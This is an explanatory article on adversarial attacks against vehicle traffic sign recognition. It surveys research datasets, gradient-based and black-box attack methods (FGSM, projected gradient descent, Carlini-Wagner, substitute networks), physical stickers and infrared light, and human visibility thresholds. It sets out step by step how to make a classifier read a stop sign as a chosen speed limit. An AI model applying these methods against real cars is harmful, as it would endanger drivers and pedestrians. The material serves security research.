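# Near-invisible targeted attacks on traffic sign recognition and their consequences for vehicle security

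## How vehicles read signs and what a targeted attack changes

Traffic sign recognition is the vehicle function that finds and identifies traffic signs in camera images. The first cars with it, sold in 2008, could read only speed limits, but the function is now common. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) searched the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found that at least 13 offer windshield cameras that read signs. Some cars only display the sign on the dashboard, while others send the result to a driver-assistance system that can slow or stop the car.

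Traffic sign recognition now depends almost entirely on neural networks, programs that learn from example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. In a well-documented technique called an adversarial attack, someone calculates a small change to an image that can make a network give a wrong answer even when a person notices nothing odd. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes this as evasion, meaning that the attacker alters the network's input but not the trained network itself. On the road, a driver could see a stop sign while the car registers a speed limit.

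### One stop sign, from camera to dashboard

As a car approaches a stop sign, the camera behind its windshield records a stream of images, and the sign is small in most of them. In Linköping University's *Traffic Signs Dataset*, recorded with a 1.3-megapixel camera, a sign 90 cm wide spans about 50 pixels at 30 metres and 25 at 60 metres.

A detector searches each image for signs and draws a box around every one it finds. A classifier then assigns the contents of each box to a class, such as "stop" or "yield". *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a survey by Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), treats these as separate tasks, and most of the attacks it lists target the classifier. Some networks, of which the YOLO family is the best known, do both in one pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, propose likely regions and then classify them.

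The classifier's output is a list of numbers, one for each class of sign it can report. The network computes a raw value zₖ for class k, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the raw values into class scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network's answer is the class with the highest score. Papers often call this score a "confidence", but a score of 0.9 does not mean that the network is right nine times out of ten. The highest score can also be below 0.5. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, gave an unaltered image of a stop sign to ResNet18, a general-purpose image network, and "stop" scored 0.90. After they altered the image, the answer changed to "speed limit 45", which scored only 0.31.

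A car reads the same sign in many frames, so one misreading may not matter. Software can track the sign from frame to frame and combine the readings, for example by majority vote. Such tracking usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but Wang and colleagues found that three of the four commercial cars they tested kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its location, a design called spatial memorization.

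Many cars also store speed limits in their navigation map and can compare them with the camera's reading. The map is least useful at road works, where limits change faster than maps are updated. Other sensors help even less. A laser scanner measures distance and shape, and Pavlitska and colleagues point out that it cannot correct a camera's misreading of the face of a sign.

Cars display different types of signs to the driver at different points. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the cars that could read speed limits showed a new limit only when the car body was halfway past the sign, because the limit applies from there on. A stop sign has to appear before the car passes it. Manufacturers keep this software closed, so outsiders know how it displays signs mostly from watching what cars do.

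### The two research datasets

Most experiments on sign classifiers use one of two collections of photographs. One is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues took its 51,840 images from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). The images show more than 1,700 physical signs, each photographed repeatedly as the car approached, and the signs range from 15 by 15 pixels to 222 by 193. The researchers also asked people to classify the test images. The public leaderboard, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB results*, lists human accuracy as 98.84% and the best network's as 99.71%. Networks that classify clean images more accurately than people can still fail on altered ones.

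The American counterpart is UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, with 47 US sign types and 7,855 labelled signs in 6,610 video frames. Some signs are only 6 pixels across, and some frames are in greyscale. Many types are rare, so experimenters usually keep only the 16 or 17 most common ones. Because experiments use these two datasets, the attacker's goal is often "speed limit 45", an American limit in miles per hour, or "speed limit 80", a German limit in kilometres per hour.

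Researchers commonly shrink the images in both sets to 32 by 32 pixels, so a network receives 3,072 numbers per image, three colour values for each pixel. If a stop sign 76 cm wide fills such an image, each pixel covers a square about 2.4 cm wide, and any finer detail blurs into its surroundings. The images are also cropped around signs that somebody has already found, so experiments on them cannot test whether a detector would have found the altered sign or framed it the same way. Testing that requires whole street scenes, and many researchers have used Tsinghua-Tencent 100K, a Chinese dataset with images of 2048 by 2048 pixels.

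### What an attacker can make the system report

Let x be the original image, x′ the attacker's version, and y the correct class. The perturbation is δ = x′ − x. If f(x) is the class the network reports for x, an untargeted misclassification is any wrong answer, f(x′) ≠ y. In a targeted misclassification, f(x′) = y*, where y* is a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand.

Researchers count targeted and untargeted attacks differently. A targeted attack success rate is the share of attempts that end in the chosen class, where an attempt may be an image, a video frame or a whole drive. Pavlitska and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that this rate can be zero even when a network misreads every altered sign, as long as it never reads one as the target.

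The choice of wrong answer matters because different signs require different behaviour. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, and obeys it, still slows down and gives way to crossing traffic, but one that reads "speed limit 80" has no reason to slow down, and its cruise control may act on the new limit. An attacker who accepts any error cannot choose between these outcomes and may well get a mild one, because networks tend to confuse signs that look alike. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), for example, an attack on a right-turn warning sign missed its target in four of 15 camera positions, and in three of those four the network classified the sign as "added lane", another warning sign.

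An attacker who chooses the error can also choose a plausible one. In one early attack, a general-purpose object detector identified a stop sign as a vase, which gives a car no instruction to follow. A believable speed limit might even pass a comparison with the map. Still, any misreading of a stop sign means the car misses the instruction to stop, which is why Eykholt and colleagues count untargeted errors as a safety risk. The difference between a targeted error and a random one is largest in a car that acts on what it reads, and smaller in one that only reminds a driver who can see the sign anyway.

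Attackers can also aim at the detector. A hiding attack makes a real sign go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the system report a sign that is not there. A targeted misclassification of a stop sign has both effects, since the vehicle misses the real instruction and receives a false one.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the network's internals and can calculate which pixels to change and in which direction. With black-box access, the attacker can only observe the network's outputs, or has to build the attack on a substitute network and hope that it also works on the target. Researchers disagree about which assumption suits a real car. Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box setting in 2017, arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a vehicle's network. In 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote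 that there was no generally effective way to do this for commercial sign readers, and they tested cars only with attacks built on substitute networks. Their position fits the public record better. A white-box result is best read as a measure of how fragile a network is, and it does not show that a stranger could fool a given car.

### Three meanings of "invisible"

News reports and papers alike call these attacks invisible, and they mean at least three different things by it.

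A change is **imperceptible** if people cannot tell the altered version from the original under stated viewing conditions. Pavlitska and colleagues came close to this in 2024 when they attacked CNN-STN, a classifier trained on LISA. They described their altered stop sign images as closely resembling the originals, but the network classified them as "speed limit 45". For the more restrained of their two attacks, the results table gives that classification a score of 0.89, while the running text puts it above 0.99. Establishing that the change is strictly imperceptible would require testing how often observers can tell the two versions apart.

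A change is **inconspicuous** if people can see it but take it for dirt, wear, graffiti or decoration. The best-known picture in this field, a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it, shows an example. Eykholt and colleagues, who made the stickers, described the result as "visible, but inconspicuous" and shaped them to resemble graffiti, on the theory that people ignore vandalism they are used to. They did not try for a fainter change because a camera has to register it, and the very faint perturbations of digital experiments may be too small for its sensor. NIST describes evasion attacks as often "stealthy and imperceptible to humans". That description fits many digital attacks but not these stickers, which any driver can see.

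A change is **outside human sight** if a camera records it but the eye cannot see it, because of its wavelength or speed. For example, many camera sensors respond to some infrared light, so a stop sign under an infrared lamp can have a bright patch in the image while a person standing next to the camera sees a plain red sign. The patch can be very large, and the attacker does not need to keep it faint. Interest in this approach is fairly recent. The 2023 survey's table of 19 attacks lists stickers, shadows, raindrops and a translucent patch on a lens, but no infrared light.

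A road inspector can spot and remove a sticker, but a sign lit by an attacker's infrared lamp will look normal to the naked eye. A suitable camera would detect the infrared light.

### Measuring the size of a change

Digital experiments usually use one of three measures of how small the perturbation δ is. Each entry δᵢ is the change to one colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255.

- **L-infinity**, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value.
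- **L2**, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, if one treats each image as a point with 3,072 coordinates.
- **L0**, ‖δ‖₀, is the number of values that changed at all, by however much. Some authors count whole pixels instead.

Researchers most often set a limit on L-infinity. They call this limit the perturbation budget and write it as ε (epsilon). For example, ε = 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The measures can give very different results for the same picture, as a calculation for a 32-by-32 colour image shows.

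| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 steps | 8 | 443 | 3,072 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 255 | 442 | 3 |
| A patch of 6 by 6 pixels goes from black to white | 255 | 2,650 | 108 |

A faint shift across the whole image and a single glaring dot are nearly the same size by L2. The dot is much larger by L-infinity, while the shift is larger by L0. A sticker is small by L0 but very large by L-infinity, so a guarantee against small L-infinity changes doesn't protect against stickers. None of the three measures visibility, which also depends on how far away the viewer stands and whether the change falls on a flat red area or along the edge of a letter.

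### Changing the data or changing the sign

To add δ to x, an attacker must be able to alter the camera's data, a capability NIST calls "testing data control". In a car, that means compromising the camera, its connection or the software that receives its images. The attacker can then set any pixel to any value, in the background as well as on the sign, and calculate a new perturbation for each frame. With that access, the attacker could also replace the stop sign in the image altogether, so keeping the change faint would mainly help the attacker avoid detection by someone who later inspects the recordings.

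The other attacker can alter only the sign or the light on it. Eykholt and colleagues considered this situation realistic for traffic, since anyone can walk up to a signpost. This attacker has much less control. They cannot change the background, the printer reproduces colours imperfectly, and one fixed change has to work from every distance and angle at which the camera might record it, even though the same sticker produces a different δ in each frame. These limits can make a targeted attack fail. When Pavlitska and colleagues printed their near-identical stop sign and moved a camera towards it, CNN-STN did not classify it as "speed limit 45" in any frame.

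*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a middle option, in which the attacker puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the road sign and the data untouched. The attacker doesn't have to alter every sign separately, but needs access to the particular car.

What an attacker can access is separate from what the attacker knows. Eykholt and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the network but access only to the sign. Wang and colleagues assumed the same access but no knowledge of the car's software. The smallest perturbations in the literature come from experiments in which the attacker has access to the camera's data, and usually to the network's internals too.

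## Digital experiments with pixel changes too small to see

In a digital experiment, researchers change an image's pixel values and feed the altered image directly to a network. They often have a copy of the network, so they can calculate which changes work best. Because nothing disturbs the image before it reaches the network, these experiments can succeed with far fainter changes than tests on real signs.

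### Finding the change

To steer a network towards the class y*, an attacker needs a quantity that falls as the network gets closer to that answer. The usual choice is the loss for the attacker's class, which is the negative logarithm of its class score:

L(x + δ, y*) = −ln p(y*)

Here p(y*) is the score of the attacker's class when the network's input is x + δ. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a loss of 4.6, and a score of 0.9 to a loss of 0.1. The targeted attack is then an optimisation problem:

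minimise L(x + δ, y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Every altered pixel value must also stay between 0 and 255. An untargeted attack is easier because it only has to maximise the loss for the correct class y, and any wrong class is acceptable.

Attackers search for the best δ with gradients because no formula gives it directly for a deep network. The gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each input value, each measuring how fast the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to train a network by adjusting its weights, the numbers it has learned, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

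One of the simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, describe the untargeted version:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, whichever makes the correct class less likely. To target a particular class, the attacker replaces the correct class y with the target class y* and reverses the sign of the step.

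Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps:

1. The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. The network processes the current image, and the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for y*.
3. Each value moves by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss: δ ← δ − α · sign(∇L).
4. Any entry of δ that has gone over the budget returns to its edge: δ ← min(max(δ, −ε), ε). This is the projection. Pixel values below 0 or above 255 also return to the permitted range.
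5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the network reports y* or a fixed number of rounds is over.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 200, the budget is 4 and α is 1. After four upward steps the value is 204. A fifth would take it to 205, so the projection returns it to 204. If the gradient changes sign in a later round, the value can come down again, whereas the single-step method changes each pixel only once.

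Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner stated the problem the other way round. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that produces the attacker's class:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, z(other) − z(y*))

In this formula, z(y*) is the raw value for the attacker's class, and z(other) is the highest raw value among all the other classes. The second term is positive as long as another class is ahead and drops to zero once y* catches up. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. With a small c, the attack keeps the image almost unchanged but may fail, while a large c makes success more likely but changes the image more. The attacker tries several values of c and keeps the smallest δ that works.

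Projected gradient descent is best judged by the share of images that reach the target within a stated ε. A Carlini-Wagner attack can reach its target on nearly every image if the change δ is allowed to grow, so its success rate means little unless the size of δ is also reported.

Attacks on physical signs use a similar formula. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *Targeted Physical-World Attention Attack on Deep Learning Models in Road Sign Recognition* that the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues also minimizes the loss for the target label y* plus a penalty for the size of the change. But the sticker attack changes only part of the sign and averages the loss over many photographs.

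### Why small changes are enough

In a linear model, changing each pixel by a few steps can have a large effect. Suppose the gap between the attacker's class and the correct class, z(y*) − z(y), is a weighted sum of 3,072 input values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and that the attacker can change each value by at most 4/255, or about 0.0157.

The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight and lowers each value that has a negative one. Every input then pushes the gap in the same direction, and the total is

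3,072 × 0.02 × 0.0157 ≈ 0.96

If the signs are random instead, most of the pushes cancel out. The typical size of the sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√3,072 × 0.02 × 0.0157 ≈ 0.017

Both changes move every pixel value by exactly four steps and would look like equally faint noise. The calculated change moves the gap about 55 times as far as the random one, because √3,072 is about 55. Under the softmax formula, the calculated change multiplies the ratio of the two class scores by 2.6, while the random one increases it by less than 2%. A network that copes well with camera noise can therefore still fail on a calculated perturbation of the same strength.

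In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao made a related comparison on a traffic sign detector. Perturbations computed from estimated gradients caused many more failures than a control that added a constant equal to their average to the image. Gao calls the control random, but adding a constant is closer to changing the brightness, so the comparison supports the linear account only loosely.

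Even in the linear example, changing each value by four steps would not overturn a confident answer. If "stop" scores 0.90 and "speed limit 80" scores 0.01, the gap between their logarithms is ln 90, or about 4.5, and closing it would take about 19 steps per value. The size of the change an attacker needs depends on the weights as well as the number of inputs.

Papernot and colleagues found that, at the same small ε, perturbations transferred better between traffic-sign networks than between handwritten-digit networks. They thought this was likely because a sign image has 3,072 values and a digit image only 784, so the total change is almost four times as large. That may be right, but the two experiments also differed in their networks and in the number of classes.

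The linear account does not fully describe deep networks. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step to the perturbation limit would be the best possible attack, but in a deep network the gradient changes with the image. Yang and colleagues point out that the single-step method often misses the smallest effective change, while taking repeated steps fools networks more often and with smaller perturbations.

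The account also does little to explain why some networks are much easier to attack than others with the same number of inputs. Pavlitska and colleagues found in 2024 that the standard research networks for signs were much easier to attack than general-purpose networks, although all of them took 32-by-32 images. Training on attacked images can also make a network more resistant without changing its number of inputs. The linear example is best taken as an explanation of why many tiny changes can add up, but researchers have to measure how far they add up in a given network.

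### TrISec, a white-box attack with a chosen target

In *TrISec*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2019) trained the image network VGGNet on GTSRB and then attacked it. Their attacker knows all the network's parameters but has none of its training images. In the main example, the targeted attack makes the network classify a stop sign as "speed limit 60".

The method starts by choosing the class scores that the network should produce. It then adjusts the image until the squared difference between these scores and the actual ones is very small. After that, it shrinks the perturbation until the original and altered images are similar enough by two measures. The correlation coefficient had to be at least 0.95, and the structural similarity index at least 0.99. This index compares the patterns in small regions of the two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

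After the first round, the network already gave the attacker's class, but the noise was easy to see and structural similarity was only 0.81. By the end, after up to 50,000 rounds, the altered stop sign had a structural similarity of about 0.999, and the network misclassified it with a score of almost 0.95.

Khalid and colleagues showed this for five example signs. They gave no success rate over a test set and set no L-infinity budget. Five successes establish that the attack is possible on this network, but not how often it would work on other photographs or whether some pairs of signs are harder than others.

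The paper describes the altered images as imperceptible in both "subjective" and "objective" tests. The objective tests are the two similarity measures. For the subjective tests, the paper describes no observers, viewing distance or procedure. It also gives a good reason to distrust a single measure, because halfway through the process the altered stop sign had passed the correlation threshold, yet the authors could still see the noise. They concluded that an attacker has to use several measures, but adding a second image measure doesn't establish what people would notice.

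The same paper shows the trade-off between noise size and success in the fast gradient sign method. At full strength, the attack changed the network's answer, but structural similarity between the original and altered images fell to 0.29. When the noise was scaled down, the attack still worked at one hundredth of full strength but failed at one thousandth, where the two images were almost identical by both measures.

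### Black-box attacks on German signs

A black-box attacker cannot compute the network's gradient. Papernot and colleagues considered an attacker who sees only the label the network assigns to each image submitted. They trained a substitute network on those labels and computed the gradients on the substitute.

The traffic sign experiment targeted a network trained on 35,000 GTSRB images. The attackers had the target label 500 or 1,000 other images and trained a substitute model on the labels. They then made new images by shifting the old ones in the directions to which the substitute was most sensitive. The target labelled these too, and the cycle ran six times. Since the collection doubles in each round, starting with 1,000 images requires 64,000 queries by the paper's formula. An earlier attempt to choose the queries with random noise had failed because the substitute learned nothing useful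 from them.

Two of the substitutes classified only 71% of test images correctly, and the third only 60%. Even so, at ε = 0.3, the fast gradient sign method made the substitutes misclassify more than 98.98% of images, and the target also misclassified between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered images. The least accurate substitute worked at least as well as the others, so an attacker does not need a good copy of a network to exploit it.

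The 64% to 69% rates are untargeted, meaning they count every wrong answer, though the paper opens with the example of a stop sign that a network classifies as a yield sign. The often quoted 84.24% from the same paper is also untargeted, and it concerns handwritten digits on a commercial online service. The researchers altered only image files in the GTSRB experiment, but Pavlitska and colleagues marked it as a real-world attack in their 2023 survey.

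The ε of 0.3 is probably not a share of the full pixel range, because Papernot and colleagues had rescaled the images by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation were a quarter of that range, for example, 0.3 would correspond to about 19 steps out of 255. The researchers called the result "hard to distinguish for humans" but did not describe a test of this alongside the experiment. They also wrote that the change did not affect human recognition, which is a weaker claim, since a person can recognise a stop sign through visible noise.

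Some networks return their class scores along with the answer, so an attacker can change a few pixels slightly, see whether the score of the target class rises, and estimate the gradient from many such trials. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the Square Attack, which uses no gradients, because a network can resist gradient-based attacks without being robust. The attack changes square patches at random positions and searches for changes that bring the network closer to an error.

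Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Square Attack*, built on this method to attack a GTSRB classifier with spatial transformers, components that straighten and centre a traffic sign before the network classifies it. The 2023 survey lists the attack as black-box, targeted and purely digital, which makes it one of the closest matches to a faint, targeted change by an outsider. However, the survey does not report how small the changes were or how often the classifier output the attacker's chosen class.

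The survey also lists a targeted black-box attack by Woitschek and Schneider (2023) on the same type of network. They compared several black-box methods under the same conditions, including one that estimates gradients and one that trains a copy of the target. They designed the perturbations for physical use but, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out, tested them on 1,000 simulated transformations of the image rather than on a real sign.

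In a thesis written with support from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, Gao attacked a detector instead of a classifier. The detector was a version of Faster R-CNN that sorts German signs into prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs. Using only the detector's labels and scores, Gao altered 200 street images in ten successive rounds and obtained 2,626 detection results. The detector missed the sign in 37.66% of them and put it in the wrong group in only 1.49%. The overall failure rate rose from 27% to 61% over the ten rounds.

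The attack was designed to lower a sign's score until the detector no longer reported it, so the result is mainly evidence for a digital hiding attack. The misclassification figure also leaves out the errors that matter most to a targeted attacker, such as reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 80", because both are prohibitory signs and the detector could not tell them apart. Gao described the changes as almost impossible to see but did not test this with human viewers. The ε in the thesis multiplies the estimated gradient and goes up to 40,000, so it can't be compared with a pixel budget.

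### Carrying an attack over to another network

Attacks through a substitute depend on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to fool another. The two models can be of different types. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that neural networks and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, could each serve as a substitute for most of the other types of model tested, with decision trees as the exception.

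The linear example helps explain this. Suppose a second model also has weights of +0.02 or −0.02, but their signs match the first model's on only 60% of the inputs. A perturbation calculated for the first model shifts the second model's output in the intended direction on 60% of the inputs and in the opposite direction on 40%. The net shift is 0.2 × 0.96, or about 0.19, which is a fifth of the effect on the first model but still 11 times that of random noise. Papernot and colleagues observed that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the target.

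Targeted errors are harder to transfer to a second network. With 43 classes, an untargeted attack succeeds if any of the 42 wrong classes scores higher than the correct one, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if one particular class scores higher than all 42 others. The same pixel changes may lower the stop sign score in both networks but lead each to a different wrong class.

The digit experiment by Papernot and colleagues shows how the second network can determine which error results. As they increased the perturbation, the commercial service classified most digits as 4 or 8, whatever the original digit. At one setting, it classified 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. An attacker who wanted an 8 would have succeeded by luck, and one who wanted a 1 would mostly have failed, although both would have had a high untargeted success rate. On traffic signs, a similar pattern could favour a harmless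 class as easily as a dangerous one.

Gao also tested whether the attack transferred to three other detectors. The altered images caused more failures than random changes did, but by a much smaller margin than on the original detector. These failures were again untargeted, so they give no reason to expect that an attack aimed at a chosen class would transfer.

An attacker can avoid relying on transfer by querying the target many times, as Li and colleagues did. Online services make this possible, but a car on the road usually shows only one dashboard symbol for each sign it passes, and no class scores, so collecting 64,000 answers from it is hardly practical.

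### Newer networks and newer attacks

The classifiers in the older experiments are small by current standards. Recent work has tested newer networks, but much of it concerns patches or light instead of faint noise across the whole image. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for example, places its perturbation along the edges of signs. In white-box digital tests on Chinese sign images, the attack succeeded 89.23% of the time on MobileNet, a small network for phones and similar devices, and 91.95% on ResNet18. These figures do not establish a targeted success rate. The paper measures stealth by comparing pixels, structure, gradients and image features. It uses more measures than TrISec, but none directly tests whether people notice the perturbation.

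*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) sets a target class and attacks vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into tiles and relates every tile to the others. The three transformers correctly classified between 98.8% and 99.9% of clean GTSRB images. The researchers train another network, the generator, to produce a patch, which they place at the centre of the image, at a random position, or at the position to which a separate network is most sensitive.

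They also check whether a classifier given only the patch would assign it to the target class. If a network already classifies the patch alone as an 80 sign, the attack resembles pasting a second sign over the first. That is a real weakness, but it differs from a network misclassifying a stop sign that looks untouched.

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. A targeted attack on one would therefore have to produce a particular statement, such as "the sign shows a limit of 80". An answer in words can also be wrong in many more ways than a choice from a fixed list.

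MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, adapted vision-language models to read signs, stay in lane and detect vehicles. Attacks reduced the performance of conventional networks by 33% to 74%, but that of the vision-language models by less than 8% on average. The researchers consider this robustness inherent because they had not trained the models on attacked images.

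This is encouraging, but the figures cover all three tasks and count any loss of accuracy, so they do not measure how often an attacker could make a model report a chosen sign. Robustness to attacks that are new to a model is also a lower standard than robustness to an attacker who calculates each change for that specific model.

Other researchers have designed attacks for driving models of this type. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts an attack as successful if it lowers the quality of the model's answers or makes the model drive in an accident-prone way. The paper describes its attack as mainly untargeted. The two papers measure different things, so their results can't be compared directly, and neither measure is a targeted success rate on traffic signs.

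The following table compares the experiments with the clearest results.

| Experiment | Attacker's access | Chosen wrong class? | Result | Basis for calling it hard to see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, GTSRB | Winning class only | No | 64.24–69.03% of altered images misread | Authors' judgement |
| Khalid and colleagues, GTSRB | Full network | Yes | Five example signs, no overall rate | Two similarity measures |
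| Gao, German sign groups | Labels and scores | No, aimed at missed signs | 37.66% of detection results missed, 1.49% in the wrong group | Author's judgement |
| *The Outline of Deception*, Chinese signs | Full network | Unclear | 89.23% and 91.95% on two networks | Several image measures |

The attacks with the largest percentages in the table are not known to be both targeted and invisible. TrISec comes closest, but it was tested on five signs and an older network. A white-box attacker could very plausibly do the same to many current classifiers, since the method needs only a usable gradient. Measuring how often this would work on signs in 2026, with a change that observers have failed to notice, would require a new experiment.

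### What direct access to the image leaves out

In all these experiments, the attacker writes the perturbation directly into the image that the network receives, so printing, the lens, haze and motion blur cannot distort or weaken it. GTSRB's images are already cropped to the sign, so the perturbation is added after the point where a car's software would have found the sign, cut it out and resized it. An attacker who alters the full camera frame has to anticipate those steps, because resizing mixes neighbouring pixels and can average out fine noise.

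Rounding can also remove very small changes. A standard image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many attack programs calculate with fractions. A perturbation with an L2 size below about 28 on this scale, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each value by less than 0.5. If the software rounds each value to the nearest whole number when saving, the saved image is identical to the original.

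Each image also counts as a separate attempt in the success rates. A targeted attack on a car that combines its readings of a sign across frames would have to produce the same wrong class in enough of those frames. An untargeted success rate of 65% does not show that this would happen, because the misreadings could be spread over many classes.

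## Experiments on when people notice the change

Researchers who build digital attacks often call their altered images imperceptible based on their own judgement or an image metric. Testing whether other people would notice the changes requires an experiment in which observers judge images without knowing which ones were altered.

The relevant observer is a driver or road inspector if the attacker alters the sign, and someone who reviews the recording if the attacker alters the camera's data.

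### How to measure a visibility threshold

A visibility threshold is the size at which observers detect a change at a stated rate. The definition must include a rate because people notice a change gradually more often as it grows, and the same person may see it on one trial and miss it on the next.

In the most reliable method, called forced choice, the experimenter shows the original and the altered image in random order, and the observer has to pick the altered one. Someone who sees no difference will be right half the time. The experimenter repeats this with changes of several sizes, and the threshold is commonly the size at which observers are right 75% of the time. Because observers can't decline to answer, cautious and confident people get the same score if they see equally well.

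A change is strictly imperceptible only if observers pick out the altered image 50% of the time, as they would by guessing, and it takes many trials to establish that. In 100 trials, guessing gives between 40 and 60 right answers about 95% of the time. A person who can pick out the altered image 55% of the time would usually score in that range too.

Experimenters can also show one image at a time and ask whether it has been altered. This is closer to what an inspector does, but the answers depend on how willing people are to say yes. Suppose two observers both flag 80% of the altered images. One of them also flags 10% of the clean images, and the other flags 70% of them. The second observer mostly just says yes. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people wrongly flag. A standard formula combines the two:

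d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The first observer has a d′ of 2.1 and the second 0.3. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a d′ of about 0.95 corresponds to being right 75% of the time in a forced choice.

In a quicker method, observers use a control to increase the change until they can just see it. Each person decides what counts as just visible, so the results depend on their caution as well as their eyesight.

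### What makes a change easier to see

The threshold also depends on how people look at the image. Someone who has the original can compare the two point by point, and if they alternate in the same place on a screen, the altered parts flicker. Without the original, which a driver never has, an observer can only judge whether the image looks odd, and a slightly darker red does not look odd.

The effect of distance can be calculated for the small images in the sign datasets, where each pixel covers about 2.4 cm of a stop sign that fills the image. From 30 metres away, a square of that size spans about 2.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Normal eyesight resolves details of about 1 arcminute, so a driver could in principle make out the square at 30 metres but would struggle beyond about 80. The driver sees it best just before passing the sign, when there is the least time left to look.

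The visibility of noise also depends on the contrast within the background. Eight steps of noise are easier to see on an even patch of red than on grass or feathers, where neighbouring pixels already differ by far more than that. Vision scientists call this hiding effect masking. Traffic signs have large areas of plain colour, which hide little noise, although the edges of letters may hide some.

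Whether people notice the change also depends on their instructions. People told that some images are altered will search for flaws, while a driver usually checks only what the sign means.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, ran into several of these effects when they piloted a driving experiment in virtual reality. Many participants could not make out the surface of an altered stop sign because the scene was dim and distant objects were blurred. They often started to brake when they saw something red with the right shape, then paid the sign little attention as they got closer. The researchers brightened the scene, changed the weather and cut the car's speed from 45 to 30 miles per hour, which gave drivers 2.2 seconds instead of 1.5 for the last 30 metres.

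### Why one norm cannot be the threshold

Attack papers usually treat a limit on L-infinity or L2 as if it were a visibility threshold. But L2 can give a faint shift and a glaring dot the same size. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, changing all 3,072 values by 2 steps has exactly the same L2 size as changing the three colour values of one pixel by 64 steps:

√(3,072 × 2²) = √(3 × 64²) ≈ 111

Most people would probably miss the first change, but the second would be an obvious square on a plain red background in an enlarged image. L-infinity distinguishes them, with a value of 2 for the first and 64 for the second, but it doesn't measure how many values change or where.

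For *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) recruited 68 participants on an online work platform and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks. The participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. They used the arrow keys to strengthen a change one step at a time until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. They could go back to see the original.

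The researchers made ten kinds of change to each photograph. Eight were simple changes that made dark values brighter and bright values darker, for example in a single colour value, scattered dots, a rectangle or the whole image. The other two added noise patterns from real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. The table gives the median thresholds for four of the simple changes to the cat photograph, and the L2 values calculated from them.

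| Change to the cat photograph | Noticed at (steps) | L2 at that point | Values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red values around the eyes | 37 | 628 | 288 |
| Scattered red values | 62 | 1,052 | 288 |
| Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, all colours | 35 | 594 | 288 |
| Square of 101 by 101 pixels, all colours | 12 | 2,099 | 30,603 |

The changes in the first two rows both affect 288 red values, so at any given number of steps they have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity, and the same size in every other norm of this family, because these norms don't depend on position. Yet people noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered one only at 62, so no single limit on any such norm can match both thresholds. People noticed the larger of the two rectangles at about a third of the step size of the smaller one, although its L2 was by then more than three times as large.

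People were more sensitive to the noise of real attacks. On the panda, they noticed noise from the fast gradient sign method at 4 steps. On the macaw, the median threshold for projected gradient descent was an L2 of 1,049, equivalent to changing every value by about 2 steps. They noticed an even reduction in the macaw photograph's contrast only at an L2 of 4,402, or about 8.5 steps in every value.

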